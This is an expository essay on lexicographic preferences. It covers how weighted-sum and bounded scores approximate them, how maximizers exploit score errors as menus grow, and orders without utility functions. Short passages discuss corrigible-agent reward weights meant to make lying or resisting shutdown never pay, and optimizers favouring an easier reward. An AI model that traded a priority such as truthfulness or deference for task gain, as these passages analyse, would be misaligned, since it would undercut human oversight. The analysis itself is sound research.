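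The theorem also applies inside any rectangle of outcomes with positive width and height. If a function always gives the higher score to the outcome with more y when x is tied, it must therefore reverse some pair inside every such rectangle, however small, so its errors cannot be confined to a remote part of the plane.

The errors come from comparisons between columns. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) shows that the lexicographic order on the open unit square has a utility function in a neighbourhood of every outcome, if a neighbourhood means the outcomes ranked between two nearby ones. A small enough neighbourhood of this kind is a short piece of a single column, where y is a utility function. But a small rectangle around the same outcome contains pieces of uncountably many columns, so the theorem applies there.

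### Three functions on the unit square

The theorem shows that errors must exist but not how common they are. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and we draw two outcomes uniformly and independently. A function's misranking rate is the probability that it misranks the two outcomes.

Research on machine learning uses nearly the same measure. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* defines the ranking risk of a rule as the probability that it ranks two randomly drawn items incorrectly. The definition gives each item a real-valued quality label, which a lexicographic order cannot supply, but it uses only which label is larger. It also covers rules that compare two items directly without scoring either one. The rule "compare x, and compare y if x is tied" makes no errors, so its misranking rate is zero. Errors arise only when a score replaces this comparison.

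Consider three scores. The simplest is u = x, whose misranking rate is zero, as in the previous section.

The weighted sum x + εy, with ε at most 1, misranks a pair when the two criteria conflict and the gap d in x is no larger than ε times the gap e in y.

- The criteria conflict with probability 1/2, whatever the sizes of the gaps.
- Two uniform draws lie within t of each other with probability 2t − t². For a given e, the gap d is therefore at most εe with probability 2εe − ε²e².
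- Multiplying the two gives a misranking probability of εe − ε²e²/2 for a given e.
- The average of e is 1/3 and the average of e² is 1/6, so the misranking rate is ε/3 − ε²/12.

At ε = 0.01 this is 0.33 per cent, or about one pair in 300. Halving ε roughly halves the rate.

The third score divides the range of x into strips of equal width h, where 1/h is a whole number. The score is the integer part of x/h, plus y/2. This grid function is exact for the kind of rounded order described earlier. Under the lexicographic order, it always ranks outcomes in different strips correctly, because their integer parts differ by at least 1 and their y/2 terms differ by at most 1/2. Within a strip it ranks outcomes by y alone, which is wrong whenever the criteria conflict. Two random outcomes fall in the same strip with probability h, and the criteria then conflict half the time, so the misranking rate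 is h/2, or 0.5 per cent at h = 0.01.

### Near-ties and strips

The weighted sum and the grid function have similar misranking rates, but they misrank different pairs. The true order ranks (0.509, 0.2) above (0.501, 0.9) because its x is larger. With ε = h = 0.01, the weighted sum ranks them the same way, with scores of 0.511 and 0.510, but the grid function puts both outcomes in the same strip and reverses them, with scores of 50.10 and 50.45. The outcomes (0.5101, 0.2) and (0.5099, 0.9) are much closer in x, and the weighted sum reverses them. The grid function ranks them correctly only because a strip boundary happens to lie between them.

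The weighted sum misranks only pairs that nearly tie in x, and it does so equally often all over the unit square. Drawing both outcomes from a smaller square of side s inside it scales every gap in x and y by s, so the difference between their scores also scales by s and keeps its sign. Each error is therefore smaller, but the misranking rate is still exactly ε/3 − ε²/12.

The misranking rate depends on the region's shape. In a rectangle of width w and height k, the weighted sum behaves as it would on the unit square with weight εk/w in place of ε. With ε = 0.01, a strip of width 0.01 and height 1 is therefore equivalent to the whole square with a weight of 1, and the misranking rate is 1/3 − 1/12, or 25 per cent. At width 0.001 the rate is about 47 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as the strip narrows further, because differences in x become too small to affect the score and y determines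 almost every comparison. But in a single column, where x is exactly tied, the correct ranking depends only on y, so the weighted sum makes no errors.

The grid function misranks half of all pairs within each strip and no pairs that span two strips. In a small square inside one strip, it therefore misranks 50 per cent of pairs, while the weighted sum still misranks 0.33 per cent at ε = 0.01. The grid function is also more prone to errors that are large relative to its limit. When the gap in x is half the largest that each function can reverse, the grid function misranks about one pair in four and the weighted sum one in eight.

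The score u = x has the opposite pattern. Its misranking rate is zero in every rectangle, however narrow, but in a single column it ties every pair and so gets all of them wrong.

### When the second criterion has no upper limit

The plain weighted sum depends on y having a limited range. If y can be any real number, a large enough difference in y outweighs any difference in x. With ε = 0.01, the outcome (0.2, 100) scores 1.2 and beats (0.9, 0), which scores 0.9, although it is far worse on x.

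The bounded weighted sum x + εσ(y), where σ is increasing and takes values between 0 and 1, prevents this. The second term changes the difference between two scores by less than ε, so every misranked pair is less than ε apart in x. Shi and colleagues use the logistic function, σ(y) = eʸ/(1 + eʸ), and Zheng uses arctan(y)/π, whose range has the same length but is centred on zero.

The bounded weighted sum's misranking rate depends on σ and on the distribution of y. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of y. The earlier calculation still holds if e is the gap between the two values of σ(y). Two independent draws from any distribution between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1/2 on average, so the misranking rate is at most ε/2. σ(y) can also be the proportion of outcomes whose second criterion is no higher than y. If y has a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere,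 σ(y) is then uniform, and the misranking rate is again ε/3 − ε²/12.

Computers' limited numerical precision adds a further error. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the logistic function returns exactly 1 for every y above about 37. Two outcomes that differ only in y therefore get the same score if both values exceed that level, even though σ is strictly increasing in theory.

| Function | Pairs it misranks | Misranking rate | Largest gap in x it can reverse |
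|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | Exact ties in x with different y | 0 | None, since it only ties pairs |
| Weighted sum x + εy, with y between 0 and 1 | Conflicting pairs whose gap in x is at most ε times their gap in y | ε/3 − ε²/12 (0.33% at ε = 0.01) | Any gap below ε |
| Grid function, integer part of x/h plus y/2 | Pairs in the same strip where the outcome with more x does not have more y | h/2 (0.5% at h = 0.01) | Any gap below h |
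| Bounded weighted sum x + εσ(y), with y unbounded | Conflicting pairs whose gap in x is at most ε times their gap in σ(y) | At most ε/2; ε/3 − ε²/12 if σ(y) is uniform | Any gap below ε |

The rates assume that x is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of y. The largest reversible gap does not depend on the distribution, so it is more useful to someone who doesn't know which outcomes will arise.

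It also explains why a score can be exact when x takes only whole-number values, like the rounded criterion in the first section. A second term whose values always differ by less than 1 cannot reverse a difference of 1 or more. Zheng's score x + arctan(y)/π works for this reason. Planners use the same fact to optimize two objectives in order of priority with a single score. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) combines two whole-number objectives by dividing the secondary one by its highest attainable value plus 1. If the secondary objective can reach at most 400, it is divided by 401 and adds at most 400/401 to the score.

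### A misranking rate of zero

On the unit square, any function with a misranking rate of exactly zero must be constant in y at almost every x. A rate near zero therefore does not show that an approximation has captured both criteria.

The proof works for any function v regular enough for the probabilities to exist. For each rational number q, let S(q) be the set of values of x at which a random y has a positive chance of putting v above q and a positive chance of putting it below q. If a random x has a positive chance of lying in S(q), then two independently drawn outcomes have a positive chance of both having x in S(q), with the outcome that has more x scoring below q and the other scoring above it. This is a reversal, so the misranking rate is positive. If the rate is zero, then every S(q) has probability zero, and so does their union, because there are only countably many rational numbers.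 At every x outside this union, no rational number separates the values of v in this way, so v is the same for almost every y.

More data does not help if it consists of random pairs. Chambers and colleagues, whose statistical model uses such pairs, point out that they cannot distinguish two preferences that differ only at a single point, and rule out such cases by assumption. The lexicographic order and "only x matters" differ on many more pairs than that, but only on pairs that tie exactly in x. An endless series of random draws from the unit square will, with probability 1, never include such a pair.

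This matters for anyone who learns a score from comparisons. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) is about learning reward functions, numerical scores that describe what a decision-maker is trying to achieve, and notes that using several in order of priority is often necessary as well as convenient. A test on random pairs would not reveal the need for a second function, and a designer who chose the score with the fewest errors would pick one that ignores y. Out of 1,000 random pairs from the unit square, x alone gets all of them right with probability 1, while the weighted sum with ε = 0.01 gets about three wrong and the grid function with h = 0.01 about five.

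Testing whether a score has captured the second criterion requires pairs that tie exactly on the first. On 1,000 such pairs with different values of y, x alone gets every pair wrong and the other two scores get every pair right. Pairs that nearly tie do not test this. When the gap in x is 0.001, x alone makes no errors, while the weighted sum misranks about 40 per cent of pairs and the grid function about 45 per cent.

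## When a maximizer selects the errors

A maximizer takes the highest-scoring option on its menu, the set of options within its reach. Its choice depends only on which option is on top, so a score that misranks very few random pairs can still lead it to the wrong option, and a score that misranks many can lead it to the right one.

### Errors that do not affect the choice

Some scheduling methods work even though their scores misrank many pairs of schedules. In *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling*, Letsios and Misener (2019) assign jobs to identical machines so that the machine that runs longest finishes as early as possible, then the next longest, and so on. One method they describe replaces these priorities with a weighted sum, where each machine's finishing time counts B times as much as the next one's. The standard advice is to make B very large. They set B =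 2 and still got the lexicographically best schedule on the test problems the software solved in time.

With three machines and B = 2, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. A schedule with finishing times of 10, 10 and 0 hours is truly better than one with times of 11, 5 and 4, because its longest time is shorter. Their weighted totals are 60 and 58, and lower is better, so the weighted sum ranks the two in the wrong order. This error does no harm if the menu also contains a schedule with times of 7, 7 and 6, which is truly better than both and has a total of 48.

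The same happens on the unit square, where x and y both range from 0 to 1 and more of each is better. For any positive ε, the weighted sum x + εy is highest at (1, 1), which is also the true optimum under the lexicographic order. At ε = 0.01, the weighted sum misranks about one random pair in 300, but it never misranks a pair that includes (1, 1), because no option beats (1, 1) on either criterion.

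If the maximizer chooses from only n random options in the square, usually no option is best on both criteria. For n much larger than 1/ε, the maximizer nearly always misses the true optimum, but the x of its choice falls short of 1 by only about ½√(πε/2n) on average. With ε = 0.01 and a million options, the shortfall is about 0.00006, and roughly 60 of the million options are truly better than the one chosen.

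The share of better options measures error without needing a true utility function. It is the fraction of the menu that the true order ranks strictly above the chosen option. The count of 60 in a million is an example. On the square, this share tends to zero as n grows.

### A curved frontier

The frontier of a menu consists of the options for which no other option is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. A maximizer of a weighted sum always picks from the frontier if all the weights are positive. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states this standard result for minimization, which differs only in sign. The frontier of the full square is the single point (1, 1), so the maximizer cannot choose wrongly. Most practical problems have a longer frontier, along which more of one criterion means less of the other.

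If the menu is the quarter circle x = cos θ, y = sin θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the true optimum is (1, 0), which has the most x. The weighted sum cos θ + ε sin θ is highest where its derivative, −sin θ + ε cos θ, is zero, which means tan θ = ε. At ε = 0.1 the maximizer therefore picks an angle of about 5.7 degrees, where y = 0.0995 and x = 0.995, which is 0.005 less than at the true optimum. Every option at a smaller angle is truly better, and measured by angle, these options make up 6.3 per cent of the menu.

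Shrinking ε helps but never makes the choice correct. At ε = 0.01, the loss in x is 0.00005 and the share of better options is 0.64 per cent. The loss falls roughly with the square of ε, while the share of better options falls only in proportion to ε. The share also depends on which other options are available. Adding all the options inside the quarter circle leaves the choice unchanged, but at ε = 0.1 it lowers the share of better options from 6.3 per cent to 0.04 per cent, because most of the added options have much less x.

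The problem arises because the circle is vertical at (1, 0). Moving up the circle by a small angle θ, in radians, increases y by about θ and decreases x by about θ²/2. For any positive ε, the gain of εθ exceeds the loss of θ²/2 when θ is between 0 and 2ε.

A similar comparison works on any menu. Let (x\*, y\*) be the true optimum. An option (x, y) with less x scores higher than the optimum exactly when

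(y − y\*)/(x\* − x) > 1/ε.

The left-hand side is the option's exchange rate, the amount of y it adds for each unit of x it gives up. If every exchange rate on the menu is below 1/ε, the maximizer picks the true optimum, no matter how many other pairs its score misranks. If any rate is above 1/ε, it picks a different option. On the quarter circle, the exchange rate at angle θ is 1/tan(θ/2), which grows without limit as θ shrinks, so the maximizer misses the true optimum for every positive ε.

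Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, prove a general version of this condition. They compare two problems, where f and φ are convex and the menu is a closed convex set. The first is to minimize f and break ties by minimizing φ, and the second is to minimize f + δφ. The two problems have the same solutions for all small enough δ if and only if the tie-breaking problem has a Lagrange multiplier μ. In the terms used here, a Lagrange multiplier is a finite upper limit on the exchange rates, and any δ below 1/μ is small enough. They also construct an example on a curved cone in three dimensions, where the solution for δ approaches the right one as δ shrinks but never reaches it. At δ = 0.1, the solution's value of f is about 0.002 above the minimum.

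Friedlander and Tseng show that this problem does not arise when f is linear and the menu has flat sides, because a small enough δ then always exists. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a formula for a safe weight when the objectives are linear and all coefficients are whole numbers. Each objective must count at least N times as much as the next, where N is three times the product of the largest absolute subdeterminant of the constraint coefficients and the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective.

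For example, suppose the menu consists of all non-negative x and y with 10x + y ≤ b. The largest subdeterminant is 10 and each objective's coefficients sum to 1, so the formula gives N = 30, or ε = 1/30. The highest exchange rate on this menu is 10, so any ε below 1/10 would work, and the formula's ε is a third of that bound. The same ε works for every b. If b is a million, the menu includes an option with a million units of y, and the maximizer still picks the option with the most x. A large y is therefore harmless if gaining each unit of it means giving up enough x.

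### A limit on the loss

Even when the maximizer picks the wrong option, the loss in x is at most ε times the range of y on the menu. To prove this, let (x̂, ŷ) be the chosen option and (x, y) any other. The chosen option has the highest score, so

x̂ + εŷ ≥ x + εy, and therefore x − x̂ ≤ ε(ŷ − y).

The difference ŷ − y is at most the range of y, the gap between its highest and lowest values. This holds for every option, including those with the most x.

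The inequality also fixes the direction of the error. If (x, y) is the true optimum, then x is at least x̂, so ŷ is at least y. The maximizer may give up x to gain y.

In the earlier example of four reservoirs, the regulator scored each reservoir by its purity in per cent plus 0.0005 times its savings in millions of dollars. Savings ranged from 2 to 40 million, so the regulator could have known in advance that the choice would lose at most 0.0005 × 38 = 0.019 percentage points of purity. Reservoir D scored highest, and it is 0.0001 percentage points less pure than the purest.

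A maximizer can lose only a little x even when every other option is better than the one it picks. On the options (εs/2, 1 − s), with s between 0 and 1, the weighted sum reverses the preference between every pair, as in an earlier example. The maximizer therefore picks s = 0, the worst option on the menu, which has only ε/2 less x than the best. Such a menu exists for every positive ε.

### When the reachable y grows

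The limit on the loss is useful only if the designer knows the range of y. A stronger optimizer may have a larger menu to choose from than the designer had in mind, and the same ε can be far too big for that menu.

In the set of options (1 − t, Kt), with t between 0 and 1, each unit of x given up gains K units of y. The score is 1 + (εK − 1)t, which falls with t if K is below 1/ε and rises with t if K is above it. The maximizer therefore switches from the best option, (1, 0), to the worst, (0, K), as K rises past 1/ε.

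At ε = 0.001 the switch comes at K = 1,000. With K = 500 the score is 1 − 0.5t, which ranks every pair correctly. With K = 2,000 it is 1 + t, which reverses every pair. A designer who tested the score on the first menu would find no errors.

If the maximizer can also throw y away, it can reach every option (1 − t, y) with y between 0 and Kt. The menu for K = 2,000 then contains the menu for K = 500, including the true optimum, yet the option the maximizer picks from the larger menu is worse by the true preferences than the one it picks from the smaller menu.

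At exactly K = 1/ε, all options on the straight frontier tie. Such ties are rare. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that, for almost every set of weights, all options that share the best score have the same values on every criterion. The frontier's shape determines how abruptly the choice changes as K grows. The table gives the loss in x at ε = 0.001.

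| Frontier, for t between 0 and 1 | K = 500 | K = 1,500 | K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: (1 − t, Kt) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowed inward: (1 − t, Kt²) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowed outward: (1 − t, K√t) | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1 |

On the frontier that bows inward, a weighted sum can select only the two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes for frontiers of this shape. On the frontier that bows outward, the loss grows gradually, which gives some warning, but the choice is wrong for every positive K.

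Sudden switches also make weights hard to tune. On the straight frontier with K = 2,000, a weight of 0.00049 leads to x = 1 and a weight of 0.00051 leads to x = 0. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report a practical version of this problem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They say the link between the weights and the results can be highly non-linear. In their work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single combined reward than with separate ones. They add that in some environments no weights lead to the best compromise. On the straight frontier, for instance, no weight singles out x = 0.5.

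Searching a fixed menu more thoroughly can also make the result worse. Suppose the maximizer draws n values of t at random between 0 and 1 and takes the option with the highest score. On average, n random points divide the interval into n + 1 equal gaps. With K = 500, the maximizer takes the smallest t, so its expected x is n/(n + 1), and more search brings it closer to the best option. With K = 2,000, which is past the switch, it takes the largest t, so its expected x is 1/(n + 1), and any search does worse on average than a single random pick. The expected x is 0.5 for one random pick, 0.1 for the highest-scoring of 9 and 0.01 for the highest-scoring of 99.

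More search can also help at first and then do harm. Suppose that 99 per cent of the options have y = 0 and an x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while the remaining 1 per cent have x = 0 and y = 2,000. At ε = 0.001 these rare options score 2, above all the others. The expected x of the highest-scoring of n random picks is 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1). It rises from about 0.5 for one pick to 0.82 for 10, then falls to 0.36 for 100 and almost to zero for 1,000. Someone who tested only small samples would conclude that more search is better.

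If y has no upper limit, there may be no safe weight even for a single menu. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* gives an example. A planner wants to make a number u as small as possible but must keep a response v at or above 0. The response is the larger of u and −1, so the best permitted choice is u = 0. If the requirement is replaced with a penalty of M for each unit by which v falls short of 0, the shortfall is at most 1 and the penalty is at most M, but u can fall without limit. For every finite M, the planner therefore gains by breaking the requirement. The paper points out that this example contradicts an earlier theorem, which did not assume that the penalized problem was bounded.

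A related difficulty arises when language models are trained with several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and one for keeping answers within a length limit. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that if one reward is much easier to raise than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights, and even a much larger weight on the priority reward may not prevent this. A weight that looks large enough may therefore also fail because training does not reach the point where the weighted sum is highest.

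Their remedy is to count the easier reward only when the priority reward reaches a set threshold. Models trained this way did better on the priority objective than models trained only with a larger weight on it. The method only requires the model to reach the threshold, although Liu and colleagues describe it as forcing the model to maximize the priority reward first. On the straight frontier with K = 2,000 and ε = 0.001, counting y only when x is at least 0.9 leads the maximizer to x = 0.9, which is short of 1 but still much better than 0.

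### Limiting what y can contribute

The bounded weighted sum x + εσ(y) keeps the loss in x below ε on every menu, because σ takes values strictly between 0 and 1. The proof is the same as before. If (x̂, ŷ) has the highest score, then for every other option (x, y),

x − x̂ ≤ ε(σ(ŷ) − σ(y)) < εσ(ŷ) < ε.

The range of y no longer appears. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.001 can set ε = 0.001 without knowing anything about the menu except that some option on it attains the highest score.

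On the straight frontier, let σ be the logistic function used earlier. At ε = 0.001 the maximizer picks the true optimum for every K up to 4,000, because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. It gives up about 0.0002 of x at K = 10,000, but only about 0.000007 at K = 1,000,000. The loss is smaller at the larger K because σ levels off, so the maximizer can bring σ close to its maximum by giving up very little x. Maximizing the plain weighted sum loses all of x at both K = 10,000 and K = 1,000,000.

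Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, relies on a similar limit in a design for AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. The design scores behaviour by a weighted sum of five terms, which run from deferring to a human, through preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact, down to usefulness at the task. A lie lowers the truthfulness term by 2. It can raise the impact term by at most 1 and the task term by at most 2B, where B is a limit on the size of the task utility. If α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truthfulness, impact and the task, lying never pays as long as

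α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Without a finite B, no weights would satisfy this condition. Nayebi proves that, for a single round of interaction, weights with large enough gaps enforce the priorities exactly. This works because a lie always lowers the truthfulness term by the same amount, so options never differ only slightly in truthfulness. The impact term, however, can take intermediate values, and its condition, α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|, includes a constant c between −1 and 0. As c approaches zero, the required α₄ grows without limit.

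When the first criterion does vary continuously, someone with an absolute priority can object that a guarantee of a small loss is worthless. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, a lexicographic objective ranks an infinitesimal increase in the first priority above a large increase in the second. On this view, a maximizer that gives up 0.0002 of x for any amount of y has made the wrong trade. The order doesn't even determine whether 0.0002 is small, because any increasing rescaling of x leaves the order unchanged but can turn a loss below ε into one far above it.

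The objection is right that the guarantee does not make the choice correct, but part of the guarantee makes sense in terms of the order alone. The chosen option is truly better than every option whose x is at least ε below the highest on the menu, so any better option must have an x less than ε below the highest. If few options are that close, only a small share of the menu can be better than the chosen one. If all of them are, the maximizer may still pick the worst. For example, on the options (0.1εs, 1 − s), with s between 0 and 1, the logistic version picks s = 0, which has the least x.

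The objection does not apply when the first criterion is yes or no. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that refuses to fetch coffee by car because doing so would violate the rule "don't kill". If the first criterion is 1 when the robot obeys the rule and 0 when it breaks it, the bounded weighted sum with ε at most 1 is exact, as it is for any whole-number criterion. The objection does apply if the criterion is the probability of killing someone, because that varies continuously.

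### When x reaches its ceiling

The simplest way to avoid trading x for y is to leave y out of the score. A maximizer of u = x always picks an option with the most x. The score's only errors are ties, which are rare among random pairs, but maximizing can make them common.

Many criteria have a ceiling. For example, the share of a reservoir's water samples that pass a safety test cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent of options reach the ceiling, x = 1, and that the others have an x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let y be uniform between 0 and 1, independently of x. Only one random pair in 10,000 has both options at the ceiling, so x alone has a very low misranking rate. But among 1,000 random options, about 10 are at the ceiling, and the probability that at least two are is 99.95 per cent, so the maximizer nearly always has to choose between options tied at the highest score.

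If the maximizer picks at random among the options at the ceiling, its expected y is 0.5, however many options it searches. The true order would pick the one with the highest y, which averages 0.90 among 1,000 options and approaches 1 as the number grows. The share of options better than the chosen one stays small despite this failure, because at most 1 per cent of options are at the ceiling. In practice, the choice may not be random. A program that returns the first option it finds at the ceiling will favour options that are easy to find, and if the easiest way to pass every test is also the most expensive, its expected y will be below 0.5.

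Adding y back with a small weight breaks these ties. With ε = 0.001, the option on this menu that maximizes the weighted sum has at most 0.001 less x than the true optimum, and at least as much y.

Whether a maximizer selects the errors therefore depends on the score it maximizes and on the best options available. A maximizer of x + εy picks the wrong option when an option offers more than 1/ε extra units of y for each unit of x it gives up relative to the true optimum. If x ranges only from 0 to 1, this must happen once some option has over 1/ε more y than the true optimum, so no fixed ε is safe if the extra y available can grow without limit. Bounding the second term keeps the loss in x below ε even then. A maximizer of x alone goes wrong when several options with different values of y tie for the highest x. If x has a ceiling, a more thorough search makes such ties more likely.

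## Orders that rise without end

Absolute priorities between continuously varying goods are one kind of preference without a utility function. Long orders are another, because they contain an uncountable well-ordered ascent or the reverse of one. A function that never reverses the lexicographic order can still rank the columns correctly and ignore only the differences within them, as u = x does. But a function that never reverses a long ascent must give the same value to every outcome above some level, and a maximizer ends up among those outcomes.

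### A ladder with uncountably many rungs

The simplest long order is the first uncountable ordinal, written ω₁. Its members are like the rungs of a ladder, with higher rungs preferred. The lowest rungs are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Above all of these is a rung called ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then another rung above all of those, and the pattern continues without end. The ladder contains every rung that has only countably many rungs below it. There are uncountably many such rungs, because if there were only countably many, a rung placed above them all would also have only countably many below it, and the ladder would have left it out.

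Any non-empty set of rungs has a lowest member, but for any countable list of rungs, some rung lies above them all. Each listed rung has only countably many rungs below it, so the listed rungs and everything below them form a countable set. The ladder has uncountably many rungs, so some rung lies outside that set, and it must be higher than every rung on the list.

Now let v be a real-valued function on the ladder that never reverses a preference, so v never falls as one climbs. Then v is constant from some rung on. To prove this, for each rational number q that v exceeds somewhere, mark the lowest rung where it does. Only countably many rungs are marked, so some rung β lies above them all. Suppose v were higher at some rung γ above β. Some rational q would then lie strictly between v(β) and v(γ). Since v(γ) exceeds q, the marked rung for q exists and lies below β. But v exceeds q at that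 rung and never falls after it, so v(β) exceeds q too, which contradicts the choice of q.

The real numbers run out when one tries to write down a utility function for the ladder. If rung k gets the score k, no real number is large enough for rung ω. The scores 1 − 1/(k + 1) leave room for ω at 1, and the rungs ω + k can then have the scores 2 − 1/(k + 1). After infinitely many such stretches, no larger real number is left, and one has to squeeze all the earlier scores together to make room for the next rung. Squeezing works for any countable height, because countable sets always have a utility function, but it cannot make room for the whole ladder.

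The ties remain even if the preference is required to be continuous. The first section described continuous preferences that have no utility function. They rank outcomes by height on a ladder like this one, with ordinary intervals between the rungs. Any v that never reverses such a preference is constant on the rungs from some level on, so it is also constant between them.

Even if v is allowed to reverse some pairs, it makes errors above every level of the ladder. Any real-valued function on the ladder, however irregular, misranks a pair in every uncountable set of rungs. If it ranked every pair in such a set correctly, the intervals between its values at each member and the next member up would be disjoint and uncountably many, which is impossible, as in the lexicographic case. The rungs above any given level form an uncountable set, so they include a misranked pair.

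### Ties at the top and ties at the bottom

A maximizer of a non-reversing v picks a rung where v is highest, and every rung from β on has that highest value. Whichever it picks, all but countably many of the options are truly better. A perfect chooser would do no better on the full ladder, though, because it has no best rung. A menu that stops at some rung θ above β is a fairer test. The best option is then θ, but v gives every rung from β to θ the same score, so the maximizer may pick any of them.

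Scores that preserve every strict preference do not have this problem. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, study functions that give indifferent outcomes equal values and give a strictly preferred outcome a higher value than the alternative. Any option that maximizes such a function is undominated, meaning that no other option on the menu is strictly preferred to it. A function that only avoids reversals does not guarantee this.

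How much this matters depends on how far the menu reaches. A designer who knows θ in advance can rank every rung up to θ correctly, because there are only countably many. If the menu later grows past the rung where the function becomes constant, the maximizer may gain nothing from the new options. This failure is milder than the one on the straight frontier in the previous section, where a larger menu led a maximizer of the weighted sum from the best option to the worst. Here, if v is correct up to β, a maximizer that can reach β never picks anything below it.

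If the ladder is turned upside down, rung 0 is the best outcome and each higher rung is worse. The same proof shows that a function that never reverses this preference is constant from some rung on, but the ties are now among the worst outcomes. Every non-empty menu has a best option, its lowest-numbered rung. If v ranks the first β rungs correctly and puts them above the rest, the maximizer picks the best option from any menu that contains at least one of them. It goes wrong only if every option lies beyond those rungs, where the outcomes are all very bad and v no longer distinguishes them.

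Theorems about the existence of utility functions usually treat long ascents and long descents alike. Bosi and colleagues, for example, call a chain short if it is long in neither direction. For a maximizer, though, an approximation to a long descent does no harm as long as some tolerable option is available, while an approximation to a long ascent fails once the maximizer can reach options high enough in the order.

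### A sequence that is eventually correct

A sequence of functions can still rank every pair of rungs correctly from some point on. The ladder has no more rungs than there are real numbers, so the size limit on such sequences does not rule this out. The construction gives each rung α an infinite row of whole numbers, u₁(α), u₂(α), u₃(α), …. One row eventually dominates another if its entries are larger from some position on. The aim is for each rung's row to eventually dominate the row of every lower rung.

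Rung 0 gets a row of zeros. For any higher rung α, arrange the rungs below it in a sequence α₁, α₂, α₃, …, repeating some if there are only finitely many. This is possible because α has only countably many rungs below it. Then let

uₙ(α) = 1 + the largest of uₙ(α₁), uₙ(α₂), …, uₙ(αₙ).

From position k on, this maximum includes the entry for αₖ, so uₙ(α) is greater than uₙ(αₖ) for every n ≥ k. The functions u₁, u₂, u₃, … are therefore eventually correct, and the waiting time for the pair α and αₖ is at most k. Choosing an arrangement for every rung at once requires the axiom of choice, so the proof gives no formula for the whole sequence.

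The lowest rungs do have simple formulas. If we arrange the rungs below each one in their natural order, uₙ gives rung k the smaller of k and n, and gives ω the score n. So u₁₀ ties rungs 10, 11, 12 and so on with ω, at a score of 10, while u₁₁ puts rung 10 below the others but leaves them tied.

On a menu of the rungs 0, 1, 2, … and ω, every uₙ ties ω with infinitely many lower rungs, so maximizing uₙ doesn't guarantee choosing ω, however large n is. Yet this menu has an exact utility function, which gives rung k the score 1 − 1/(k + 1) and ω the score 1. Eventually ranking each pair correctly therefore doesn't guarantee a correct choice from an infinite menu, even one with an exact utility function.

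For a less abstract example of a long order, suppose each row lists someone's income year by year, forever, and the chooser prefers whichever stream is ahead in every year after some point. On these streams the preference is complete and transitive, and it has the same order structure as the ladder. The function uₙ is the income in year n. For any two streams, the better one has the higher income in any distant enough year, but no single year is distant enough for all pairs. Any score that never reverses the preference must give the same value to every stream beyond some level.

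### Alexander's fixed threshold

Much shorter ascents cause trouble if a score has to show more than the ranking. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, considers collections in which some items are "significantly less" than others, which he writes as x ≪ y. He calls a collection Archimedean if every endless ascent x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … eventually passes every item, so that for each y there is some i with y ≪ xᵢ. A function f accurately measures the collection if there is a fixed threshold r > 0 such that, for all items x and y,

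x ≪ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

His Proposition 5 states that no real-valued function accurately measures a non-Archimedean collection. Such a collection contains an endless ascent x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and an item y that is not significantly less than any xᵢ. Suppose that f accurately measured it. Each step of the ascent would raise f by at least r, so f(xᵢ) would be at least f(x₀) + ir. For a large enough i, this is more than f(y) + r. The definition would then require y ≪ xᵢ, which is false. For example, if r = 1, f(x₀) = 0 and f(y) = 1,000, then f(x₁₀₀₁) is at least 1,001, so y would have to be significantly less than x₁₀₀₁. (Alexander's own proof uses a least upper bound instead of adding up the steps.)

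One of his illustrations is an endless sequence of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. Another is a robotic surgeon with an endless sequence of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. As with the ladder, the direction matters, because real-valued scores must crowd together among the best songs, which a composing program is trying to reach, but only among the worst procedures, which a surgeon with a good option avoids.

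Both examples have a utility function. If the songs in the sequence are x₁, x₂, x₃, …, then scoring xₙ at 1 − 1/n and the song above them all at 1 ranks every pair correctly. But no score that ranks them correctly can also keep neighbouring songs at least r apart. Alexander's theorem therefore rules out equal spacing but leaves open whether the order has a utility function.

Economists had met this obstacle before in work on semiorders, which describe choosers who notice a difference only when it exceeds some threshold. A Scott–Suppes representation of a semiorder is a function u for which y is strictly better than x exactly when u(y) > u(x) + 1. Alexander's definition is almost the same, but he counts a difference of exactly r as significant. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) recall in *Partial Representations of Orderings* that such a function can exist only if the semiorder is regular. Regularity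 means that no item lies above an endless ascent or below an endless descent, so it covers both the songs and the surgical procedures.

*A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) cites a theorem that a "typical" semiorder has a Scott–Suppes representation exactly when it is regular and s-separable. S-separability is a countability requirement similar to the one in Debreu's theorem. An uncountable ladder violates it, whereas Alexander's sequence of songs violates only regularity.

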